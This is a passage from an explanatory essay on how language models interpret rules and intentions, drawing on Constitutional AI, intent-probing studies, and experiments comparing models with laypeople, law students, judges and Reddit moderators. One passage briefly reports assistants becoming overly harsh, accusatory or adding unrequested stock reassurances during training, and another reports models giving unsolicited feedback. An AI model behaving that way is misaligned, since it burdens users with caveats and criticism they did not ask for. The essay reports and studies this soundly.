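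The formula also assumes that training reaches the best solution. Stopping early would leave A below 98%, but imperfect optimization can also narrow a model's output too much. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports toy experiments with β = 0.02 on very simple models, which choose each symbol based on the one before it. After training, 99.6% of the output was valid, but almost all the variety was gone. On a scale from 0 (identical to the ideal distribution) to 1 (no overlap), the trained models averaged 0.70, although a model of the same type could have reached 0.36. The derivation therefore shows how a modest majority can grow, but it doesn't predict that any particular assistant will end up at 98%.

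### Principles that a model applies

*Constitutional AI*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's judgments under written principles, but kept human ratings of helpfulness. The researchers wrote 16 principles for each of two training stages, and they describe their choice of principles as ad hoc.

The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it typically complies. They then ask it to identify ways in which its response is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. In the published example, the assistant describes the hacking as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. When asked to remove the harmful content, it rewrites its response to advise against the hacking.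 The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite until each prompt had four revisions, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

The assistant has to interpret the principle before anyone can train a model on the result. The prompt doesn't define "harmful" or mention privacy, so the link between them comes from the assistant's earlier training. The written critique may matter less than this suggests. The researchers found many critiques inaccurate or overstated, and large models scored similarly when asked for the rewrite without a critique. In that case, the model interprets the principle while rewriting and doesn't explain how.

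In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). In the basic version, the feedback model has had no post-training. The probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words are its rating. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human raters.

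Pretrained reading habits affect training most directly through these probabilities, because the feedback model applies the principle by predicting text. Under one principle, it judges which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. It has only its pretraining and a few worked examples, which the researchers put before each question, to determine what such a person would say. The researchers describe this stage as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the preference model.

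He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this procedure with the work of courts. They identify the critique and the choice between responses as the steps that require interpretation, and observe that training aligns the model with whichever interpretation it applied there. A model told to minimize harm might count only physical harm, or it might include harm to feelings and reputation. In the guide dog case, a feedback model with the narrow reading would find both notices harmless. One with the broad reading might mark down the notice that accuses a blind visitor of breaking the rules. (Different models do disagree about how such principles apply.)

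A feedback model that gives reading A a probability of 0.6 has the same effect in the derivation as 60% of human raters preferring it, so a mild habit from pretraining could become a nearly fixed one. The Anthropic researchers had a related problem when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better behaviour. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label implies a reward gap of 0.405, while a 99% label implies 4.6. But the restriction doesn't change which response the feedback model favours, so training would still reinforce a consistent misreading.

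The people who write the principles can correct the feedback model's reading of them if they notice it. When some assistants became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to their replies, the researchers rewrote principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. Until they revised the wording, training rewarded the feedback model's reading.

### A sender's intent inside the model

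An experiment on a different kind of reading suggests that pretraining can supply an interpretation that the finished assistant does not act on. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested messages in which someone shares a thing they made. Each message ended in the same way, with a line such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence indicated that the sender either was proud and wanted recognition or wanted blunt criticism.

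Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell the two intentions apart just before the model replied. The probe was 100% accurate in six post-trained models from four families, on phrasings that weren't in its training data. A classifier that used only the words of the messages did no better than chance. The probe was 99% accurate in the base versions of two of the models, so those models had learned the distinction before post-training.

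In a harder test, senders did not state their wish. A sender might mention that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it was going into their portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. The probe still decoded the intention with 87% to 95% accuracy, compared with 65% for the word-based classifier. This comparison makes vocabulary a less plausible explanation for the result than it would be if only the probe's score were known, though a more plausible one than in the first test.

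The models did not always act on the intention. When the sender wanted recognition, three of the six refrained from unsolicited feedback in only 57% to 65% of cases, while the other three did so in 82% to 93%. Kwon raised the figure from 65% to 98% in one of the weaker models, Qwen2.5-3B, by adding an intention-related direction to its internal activity. The change was not always selective, and in the two weaker Qwen models it also removed most of the feedback that other senders had explicitly requested.

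Post-training may have caused the failures, since an assistant rewarded for being helpful might learn to offer suggestions whether or not anyone wants them. Kwon's results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because the study did not measure how the base versions replied. The messages were also artificial, and a probe shows only that information is present in the model. In a further test, on whether someone wanted support or practical help, random changes to the model's internal activity affected the replies as much as changes along the learned direction did.

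### Comparisons of base and post-trained models

Few researchers have compared base models with their post-trained versions on interpretive tasks, and the comparison closest to reading rules gave mixed results. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 short cases about insurance contracts that other researchers had already put to laypeople. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages a GPS device inside the car. The question in each case was whether an ordinary speaker of English would understand the policy to cover the loss. The table shows how often each model's more probable answer was "covered".

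| Model | "Covered" before post-training | "Covered" after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 28 | 59 |
| Llama-8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama-3B | 127 | 53 |
| Llama-1B | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma-7B | 39 | 131 |

A majority of laypeople found the loss covered in 84 cases. With post-training, the models' counts of covered cases moved in both directions, even within the Llama family. They should have moved toward a common figure if post-training had taught all these models one community's way of reading insurance contracts. Some of the extreme counts probably reflect a bias toward "yes" or "no" more than any reading of the contracts, and the verdicts often changed with the wording of the question.

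Post-training spread out Llama-70B's probabilities of "covered", which ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 across the cases before post-training and from 0.02 to 0.85 afterwards. Amplified preferences could explain this, but so could learning to answer a yes-or-no question directly. The post-trained version also matched laypeople's judgments better. With the most favourable wording for each version, its probabilities accounted for 52% of the variation in how many people found a loss covered, compared with 25% for the base version.

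Post-training improved results more consistently when models had to explain what a speaker meant. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models short conversations with two possible replies. In one, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" and the speaker can either admit to slacking off lately or reply "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models had to explain the intention behind each reply and why someone might choose it over the other. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10. Models also trained on demonstrations and preferences generally scored 8 or more.

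Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the reference explanations, which three of the researchers checked, and GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. Human ratings of a sample broadly agreed with the grades. Still, an assistant's explanation is likely to resemble one written by another assistant, and a base model may badly explain an intention it would have handled correctly in ordinary text. The scores therefore reflect skill at writing explanations as well as skill at interpretation.

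Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments and measured how much probability models gave to each response. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The difference was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language processing. It was small on average, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. The post-trained models' greater certainty did not fully explain the difference, because their most probable answers also matched people's less often.

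The two studies are compatible, because a model may explain a speaker's intention in a way graders like but still poorly predict how a varied group of people will respond. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a similar contrast in strategic games. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining, base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions by almost ten to one. The post-trained versions did better on one-shot textbook games and in the first round of longer ones, where people's choices more often match theory. If the same holds for rules, an assistant would predict the reading that people regard as correct better than the readings they actually give. However, neither these games nor most of the psychological experiments involved interpreting a rule.

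Although training models to be good assistants reduced their fit to people's responses, training them on those responses can improve it. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further to predict people's responses in part of the same collection. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted responses better than it had before that training, by about 0.28 of a standard deviation.

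## Whether models read rules like laypeople, law students or judges

A US federal appellate judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge called the answer helpful, though it did not determine the outcome of the case, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Such an answer is evidence of ordinary usage only if the model reads the policy roughly as policyholders do, because a model that reads as lawyers do would in effect give the judge another lawyer's interpretation.

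A researcher can test whether a model reads rules more like laypeople or lawyers by giving all three the same cases and comparing their answers. Only some of the experiments on finished assistants use cases on which laypeople and lawyers disagree, so a reported match with "human judgment" does not always show which group the model resembles.

### Rules whose wording and purpose conflict

Suppose a restaurant owner posts a rule against dogs because unruly pets have been disturbing customers. Four visits test how someone reads it.

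| Visitor | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, with an unruly pet dog | yes | yes |
| Derek, who is blind, with a well-trained guide dog | yes | no |
| Bill, with a badly behaved pet monkey | no | yes |
| Steve, meeting colleagues for dinner | no | no |

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked people and models to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each visitor broke the rule. They also tested four cases for each of three other rules, about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. All 16 cases were already on the web, so a model might have seen them along with people's answers. The researchers therefore wrote 16 matching cases, replacing the monkey, for example, with a squawking parrot.

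They recruited participants online and kept the answers of 115, each of whom rated either the old set or the new one. They also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B 240 times each. None of these models had training data from after May 2024, before the new cases existed. (GPT-4o failed the attention check so often that the researchers discarded more than a quarter of its answers.)

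Both people and models considered a rule's wording and its purpose. Violating the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points on the old cases and 2.78 on the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.08 to 4.2 points on the old cases and 2.62 to 3.54 on the new. Defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.56 points on the old cases and 2.43 to 3.19 on the new.

Wording had a smaller effect in the new cases, although the researchers had designed the two sets to match and had predicted no difference. They could not say what feature of the new cases caused this. All four models shifted in the same direction as people, which is some evidence that they had learned more than memorized answers. But the human shift was only 0.3 points and barely statistically significant (p = 0.036), and models trained on much the same text would tend to shift together anyway.

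In a second experiment, Nunes and colleagues tested four newer and smaller models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3). They varied the opening instructions and reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement instead of strong disagreement. These changes affected the ratings, but wording and purpose still influenced them under every variation. The estimated effect of wording (1.75 to 2.72) was roughly twice that of purpose (0.8 to 1.19). Across the variations, the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78.

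Even a correlation as high as 0.91 with laypeople is weak evidence about which interpretive strategy a model uses. For example, one hypothetical reader might lean toward the wording of rules and another toward their purpose.

| Case | Reader who leans toward wording | Reader who leans toward purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks wording and defeats purpose | 6 | 6 |
| Breaks wording only | 4 | 3 |
| Defeats purpose only | 3 | 4 |
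| Neither | 1 | 1 |

These readers disagree about every hard case. Each has an average rating of 3.5, with deviations of 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5 for the first reader and 2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −2.5 for the second. The products of the paired deviations add up to 12 and each reader's squared deviations add up to 13, so the correlation is 12/13, or 0.92. It is high because the easy cases, which make up half the set, have the most extreme ratings. A model's ratings could therefore correlate above 0.9 with those of both a community that leans toward wording and one that leans toward purpose.

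The results differ when the hard cases are considered on their own. An earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues asked people to judge, yes or no, whether someone had broken a rule. Some had to answer within 4 seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. People who waited relied more on the rule's wording. Nunes and colleagues gave the same cases to their first four models and told them about the time limit or the delay, although neither changed how long the models computed.

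One can measure a reader's lean toward wording as the rate at which they find a violation when only the wording is broken, minus the rate when only the purpose is defeated. The figure below for people is the published effect of wording minus the published effect of purpose, which equals that difference when each type of case has equal weight.

| Reader | Lean toward wording when hurried | Lean toward wording after a delay |
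|---|---|---|
| People | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Claude 3 Opus read these rules almost literally. It found a violation in 89% to 98% of the cases like the guide dog, but in only 18% to 24% of those like the monkey. Gemini Pro's answers were much closer to people's, especially those of people who answered in a hurry. The contrast might be smaller on a seven-point scale, because a yes-or-no question may lead a model that leans moderately one way to give the same answer nearly every time. Still, the two models gave very different weight to wording when it conflicted with purpose, even though both "track human judgment" by the usual statistics. Language models may differ in how they read rules, even when they are released within a few months of each other.

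The instructions about time did not change the answers of GPT-4o or Llama. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus, like people, found more violations in cases that broke only the rule's wording when they were told to reflect. Among the newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 did the opposite, giving purpose more weight when told to wait.

Nunes and colleagues regard ignoring the time instruction as a sign of competence, since mentioning four seconds to a model does not reduce its time to think. Under the repertoire hypothesis, though, a model that takes the context as a description of who is answering should imitate a hurried reader. The effects of the time instruction are poor evidence for either view, because they depended much more on the opening instructions and the scale than the effects of wording and purpose did.

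Five other models, released by early July 2026, also let the researchers vary how much reasoning they did before answering. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference for most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to wording as its reasoning effort rose, with the effect of wording falling from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, whereas people give wording more weight when they have to wait. In a sample of written reasoning, models tended to reason literally even when only the rule's purpose was defeated, and they seldom mentioned the purpose. A model's stated reasons may therefore be more literal than its answers.

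Repeated runs of one model also varied less than a group of people. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching the spread of human ratings with each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. But the standard deviation of ratings for the same case still averaged 1.16 among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the first four models, though the difference was statistically reliable only for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. A smaller spread isn't surprising, since running one model 240 times is in some ways like asking one person 240 times. It does mean that these models roughly matched laypeople's average ratings but not how much laypeople disagree.

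Nunes and colleagues compared the models with members of the public but not with lawyers. Their results are good evidence that both a rule's wording and its purpose affect how models interpret it, including in cases that were new to the models. They don't show whether lawyers would have matched the models better or worse than the public did.

### Lay judgments that contradict legal textbooks

Researchers can also test for lay reading by asking questions on which the public is known to depart from legal doctrine. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, repeated three experiments of this kind with language models in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025). He wanted to know whether courts could use models to estimate how ordinary people apply words like "reasonable" and "consent".

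Each new session with a model counted as a separate participant. Sessions share no memory, so the model could not adjust its answer in one condition to fit its answer in another. Half the sessions began with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat. The other half used the model's default assistant voice.

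The first experiment was about negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Under the Hand formula, a standard account in American law schools, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. What other people usually do is evidence but doesn't settle the matter. Christopher Jaeger had found that laypeople give more weight to what others usually do than to the cost of the precaution. His participants judged accidents in which either 90% or 10% of people took the precaution that the defendant skipped, and the precaution was either cheap or expensive.

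On Jaeger's 21-point scale, people rated skipping a common precaution 4.98 points more negligent than skipping a rare one. The cost of the precaution made a difference of about 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Arbel collected 5,529 usable answers from seven models and found that whether a precaution was common again mattered more than its cost, though the effects differed in size. The last column of this table divides the first effect by the second.

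| Participants | Effect of common practice | Effect of cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |

Arbel emphasizes that common practice carried the most weight for both people and models. This also held when the models were given personas, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro. He takes this as a sign that the models learned from how people talk about carelessness, since a model that recited the textbooks would have put cost first. The ratios support a more mixed conclusion. As ordinary assistants, the models gave cost almost as much weight as common practice, which puts them between Jaeger's participants and the textbooks. Arbel suggests that they may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to matter. He also considers that laypeople may care about cost and that Jaeger's study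 may have been too small to detect it.

The persona prompts moved the balance toward laypeople, as the repertoire hypothesis predicts, but they brought the effect of cost closer to the human figure while moving the effect of common practice further from it. All the personas were drawn from the general public. A lawyer persona would have been informative, because if models also hold lawyers' strategies, it should have pushed the balance back toward cost.

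The textbook is also an uncertain substitute for lawyers, because no lawyers judged Jaeger's accidents in this comparison, and practising lawyers may defer to common practice more than their textbooks recommend. In Fish's terms, the Hand formula is a recipe that legal scholars wrote down, and a community may not always follow its recipes in practice.

The second experiment concerned consent. A customer buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but lies about the points. Roseanna Sommers had asked laypeople how much the lie mattered to the customer and how fully he consented to the purchase, on scales from 1 to 7.

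| Participants | Importance: lie about product | Importance: lie about points | Consent: lie about product | Consent: lie about points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 5.46 | 6.31 | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Models with personas | 5.00 | 6.41 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Laypeople thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he consented more in that version. In that version, he did agree to buy the thing he received. On the conventional legal view, a lie about something that matters to the buyer undermines consent, so this pair of judgments is hard to derive from doctrine. Seven of Arbel's eight models reproduced each judgment.

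The models agreed with laypeople about which lie damages consent more, but they found much less consent than laypeople did. For the lie about the points, the models' average rating was 2.42, well below the midpoint of 4, while the lay average was 4.72. If asked yes or no, most laypeople might answer that the customer consented to the purchase, while most of the models would probably answer that he didn't. Arbel tentatively suggests that developers may have taught models to be strict about consent during post-training.

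### A hidden fee and two groups of people

The third experiment that Arbel repeated is more useful for telling communities apart, because it had both laypeople and legally trained respondents. In it, a company's salesperson and flyer promise a consumer no fees, but the fine print authorizes a $2.99 charge for each payment the company processes. Respondents rated how far the consumer consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, reports that laypeople were more inclined than legally trained respondents to believe that consumers consent to such terms and that courts will enforce them as written.

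Laypeople and legally trained respondents both rated the fee highest for enforceability, lower for consent and lowest for fairness. All eight of Arbel's models gave the same order. He presents this as a sign that models reason about contracts as laypeople do, but because the two groups gave the same order, the result can't show which one the models resemble.

The levels of the ratings are more informative. Arbel treated each model's three average ratings as a point in space and measured its distance from the lay and professional averages. With personas, five of the eight models were nearer to laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were nearer to professionals. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would be nearer to laypeople 36% of the time, so the split could easily be chance. Arbel reports this figure but later writes that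 models "speak in lay registers", a stronger claim than the result supports.

The results differed by question. On average, the models' enforceability ratings were close to those of laypeople, and their consent ratings fell about midway between the two human groups. They rated the fee as less fair than laypeople did, which placed them closer to the professionals. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had found no statistically reliable difference between laypeople and professionals on fairness. A low fairness rating is therefore little evidence of legal reading, although it counts as much as the other ratings in a model's total distance. Some of the three models classed as nearer to professionals may be there partly because of their fairness ratings, even though the human groups differed least on that question.

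Most of the models also differed from the average layperson by no more than individual laypeople commonly do. Of the 24 averages (eight models on three questions), 23 were within one standard deviation of the lay average.

Persona prompts again moved the models toward laypeople. Six of the eight came closer, and on consent the average model shifted by about a third of a point. The decrease in overall distance to laypeople was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the distance to legal professionals didn't change significantly.

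Arbel's article also leaves some doubt about who the professionals were. Its main text describes them as legally trained people from Harvard and Yale law schools, while a footnote mentions 92 clerks working in California courts. The same footnote gives a replication sample of 423 participants, 43 of them lawyers. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers use the phrase "legally trained" in their abstract, which would fit any of these groups. The difference matters because people who have studied law may read differently from people who work in courts.

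### Judges, law students and a war crimes appeal

Experienced judges and law students differ in at least one experiment. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They wrote fictitious briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue, and varied a weak precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics between judges. Law professors surveyed beforehand expected the precedent to have the larger effect.

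Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the decisions of 31 of these federal judges with those of 91 students at elite American law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but not with the precedent. The reverse was true of the students' decisions. The two groups also went through the case documents in different patterns and gave different written reasons.

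Law students and judges share a vocabulary and much of their education, so the contrast shows how practice can change the way people read. Most of the other experiments lack a case like this one, on which two identifiable groups gave opposite results. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same four versions of the case. Like the students and unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and was not affected by sympathy.

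Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. Among other prompts, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by Anthropic's model Claude and edited by the two researchers, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In January 2025, Posner and Saran wrote that prompting had "little success", but later revised this to "no success".

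This is the clearest match with one community in any of these studies, though it rests on one case and one model. The result for judges is a less secure benchmark. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) report a larger experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Judges may respond to sympathy only in some kinds of case, so a model that ignores it may still read as judges generally do. In both experiments, however, the legal materials influenced judges less than their published opinions might suggest.

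The outcome of the accident case depended on choice of law, meaning which state's law governs a dispute connected to more than one state. Under an older rule, *lex loci delicti*, the court applies the law of the place where the injury occurred. Under a modern standard, it applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which requires weighing several connections. Klerman and Spamann assigned some judges the rule and others the standard to test whether rules constrain judges more than standards do.

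Posner and Saran gave the same problem to newer models, including GPT-5, in a sequel called *Silicon Formalism*. In an April 2026 lecture summarized by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner reported that the models applied the governing law consistently and without a mistake, while human judges had reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors. He described GPT-4o's behaviour in the war crimes case as formalist, meaning it followed the legal rules strictly and disregarded considerations such as sympathy.

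The models' perfect score in the accident case shows close agreement with a textbook application of the law, but it is not evidence that they read as any group of people does. In the human experiment, judges who had to apply the modern standard tended to decide as the older rule would have required, according to the researchers' own summary, posted by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*. Some of those decisions may have been slips. Others may reflect a habit of treating the place of the accident as the most significant connection unless something strongly points elsewhere. A standard leaves judges room for that kind of discretion, and scoring it as error assumes that the answer in the doctrine is the right reading.

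### Why the models keep to the official law

Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training text. Judicial opinions contain what he calls the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning judges use to justify their decisions, and leave out much of what influenced those decisions. If a judge sympathizes with a defendant and rules for him, the opinion will probably cite precedents and not mention the sympathy. A model that learns to predict opinions would then learn to connect outcomes with precedents.

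This explanation fits the resemblance to students, who also learn law largely from published opinions and have little experience of deciding cases. It also fits one of the failed prompts, in which Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict a panel's ruling. They were asking what judges do, and the model answered as if judges do what their opinions describe. But the training text also includes a great deal by journalists, biographers and legal scholars about judges who bend the law for sympathetic parties, and the model could have used those accounts in its prediction. So if this explanation is right, the opinions must have influenced the model's answer more than those accounts did.

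Post-training might have caused this. Raters are likely to penalize an assistant that favours one defendant over another because of his personal history, since that looks like bias. As in the earlier calculation with raters, training can turn a moderate preference into a nearly invariable response, which would explain why GPT-4o dismissed sympathy even when told to consider it. If so, sympathy would have had some effect on the base model. Arbel also thinks that post-training distorted his models' ratings, and recommends comparing base models with the finished versions. The comparison on insurance contracts gives little support to a simple version of this idea, because post-training moved those models' verdicts in different directions.

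A third possibility is that the task itself called for formalism. The briefs in the war crimes case concentrated on one legal issue, and the sympathetic facts were legally irrelevant. A student who has taken many law exams would see a question about precedent with a distraction added. A model trained on exam questions and sample answers might treat it the same way. A federal judge is more likely to approach the file as an appeal by a particular man, because that is what judges normally handle.

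The failure of several prompts counts somewhat against this explanation, especially since small changes in wording often change models' legal answers. But the prompts changed only the instructions, not the case file. A better test would present the same facts in another kind of document, such as a letter asking a lawyer whether the appeal is worth pursuing. If GPT-4o then gave weight to sympathy, its formalism would be specific to the exam-like setting. To test the other explanations, a researcher could have a base model continue a judicial opinion and a newspaper report of the ruling. Posner's account predicts that precedent will decide the outcome in the opinion and sympathy will matter more in the newspaper report. If post-training is responsible for the formalism, sympathy should affect the outcome in the opinion too.

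The present evidence doesn't separate these causes, and they could easily operate together. The official story seems the most plausible starting point because it accounts for the students' behaviour as well as the model's, and post-training can't explain the students'. But post-training more easily explains the uniformity of the models' answers.

### What a formalist reading reveals about its origin

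Arbel concluded that models sound like laypeople, and Posner that they are formalists who resemble law students, but a single way of reading could explain both results. In the fee study, laypeople were more inclined than legally trained respondents to expect courts to enforce a contract as written. In the war crimes case, students were more inclined than judges to follow the precedent. In each comparison, the group with less legal experience gave more weight to what the legal text appears to require. A model that did the same would resemble laypeople when compared with legally trained respondents, and students when compared with judges.

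That would fit the single-community hypothesis, if the community is people who know the law mainly from its texts. But the hypothesis doesn't easily explain the differences between models, such as Claude 3 Opus's literal reading of house rules and Gemini Pro's more balanced one, or why persona prompts moved most of Arbel's models toward the public. A limited repertoire might explain both results. On this view, descriptions of ordinary people shifted the models somewhat because the web is full of ordinary people's judgments. Asking GPT-4o to predict judges did not shift it toward them, perhaps because judges seldom write down the considerations that distinguish them from law students.

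The studies used different models, cases and kinds of question, so this contrast between laypeople and judges could have other causes. Arbel's personas also described individuals in detail, while Posner and Saran asked models to behave like members of a profession. A direct comparison would give the same models both the fee question and the war crimes appeal, with equally detailed descriptions of a consumer, a law student and an experienced judge.

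## Whether models read community rules as moderators do

Like judges, volunteer moderators on Reddit, a large discussion site, apply short written rules to cases that nobody foresaw. Each forum, or subreddit, has its own rules and moderators. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of these rules from 2011 to 2023, found some as legalistic as "Do not post users' personal information" and others as loose as "don't be a dick". A newcomer can learn very little from the second rule about which comments moderators will remove.

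### What moderators know beyond the written rule

Suppose a forum about home wiring has the rule "Be civil". A beginner posts a photograph of a fuse box, and someone replies, "Are you trying to burn your house down?" A stranger who has only the rule and the reply could argue that the reply breaks the rule or that it doesn't.

The moderators have more information. They may have let blunt safety warnings stand many times, which gives them a precedent. They can check whether the person replying has spent the week following this beginner from thread to thread. They know whether the regulars talk to each other like this, and they remember that the forum adopted the rule because rudeness was scaring beginners away.

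Research on moderators describes the same kinds of knowledge. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which moderators applied seemingly clear rules differently depending on a user's history, the user's intentions and what was happening in the community. Precedents need interpretation too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) note that the hard part of treating like cases alike is deciding which features make them alike. A moderator might compare the fuse box reply with earlier safety warnings and keep it, or with earlier mockery of beginners and remove it.

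Little evidence of how moderators apply rules reaches a model's training text, because moderators delete posts and seldom explain why. Even in 24 subreddits that chose to publish their moderation logs, Alipour and colleagues found an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments (about 16%).

### Criteria recovered from past removals

If moderators don't write down their criteria, a researcher can try to infer them from the comments the moderators remove. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, used an existing collection of about 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed in 2016 and early 2017. They added an equal number of ordinary comments from the same period and kept 97 of the subreddits.

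They trained a separate network for each subreddit to predict removals. The network never scores a comment in one piece. The training procedure cuts a random stretch of words out of it, the network scores the stretch and the remainder separately, and the two scores together have to predict what happened to the whole comment. In a simplified form,

log odds of removal = score(stretch) + score(remainder).

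For example, in the comment "You asked a stupid question", the words "stupid question" might score 1.5 and the rest 0.5. The total of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of removal. Because the network learns to score each part separately, it can also score a phrase alone, and "stupid question" would get 82%. Kim and colleagues scored one long list of phrases with the networks for different subreddits, which showed in which subreddits each phrase tends to precede removal.

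One recovered criterion comes from r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams made up of real players. Phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predicted removal far more strongly there than elsewhere. They are polite and on topic, but they usually come from people asking for advice about their own team, and the subreddit has a rule against individual threads about a member's team or league. The rule's wording covers threads, while the data consist of comments. If moderators also removed such questions from general discussions, they were interpreting the rule according to its purpose, which was presumably to stop questions that interest only one person from swamping the forum. Kim and colleagues could not check this because the data don't record which kind of thread a comment came from.

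Other criteria had even less basis in the written rules. In r/Games, moderators often removed comments that criticized game companies, apparently because they thought the comments added nothing to the discussion. Place names, such as Utah, also predicted removal in r/Games, which suggests that moderators interpreted "off-topic" unusually strictly.

Kim and colleagues then compared these specially trained networks with ChatGPT. The table gives each system's AUC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen removed comment as more likely to be removed than a randomly chosen comment from the other group. Guessing would score 0.5. BERT is an older, much smaller language model that the researchers trained on past removals.

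| System | Information about the community | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | none | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT | the subreddit's name | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | the subreddit's written rules | 0.63 |
| BERT | removals pooled from 60 subreddits | 0.80 |
| BERT | the subreddit's own removals | 0.90 |

The increase from 0.59 to 0.72 is evidence for the repertoire hypothesis. Like Fish's announcement that the list was a poem, a subreddit's name contains no instructions, yet it brought ChatGPT's answers closer to the moderators' decisions. ChatGPT had evidently learned something about what these communities allow, although much of this may have been knowledge of their topics.

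The lower score with the written rules is harder to interpret because the question also changed. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the name, they asked whether a comment would be deleted, which calls for predicting what moderators would do. With the rules, they instead asked whether the text was prohibited, which calls for applying the rules. They suggest that the rules added little because about 70% of violations are things like abuse and spam that ChatGPT already recognized, while the criteria for more specific rules often cannot be inferred from their wording.

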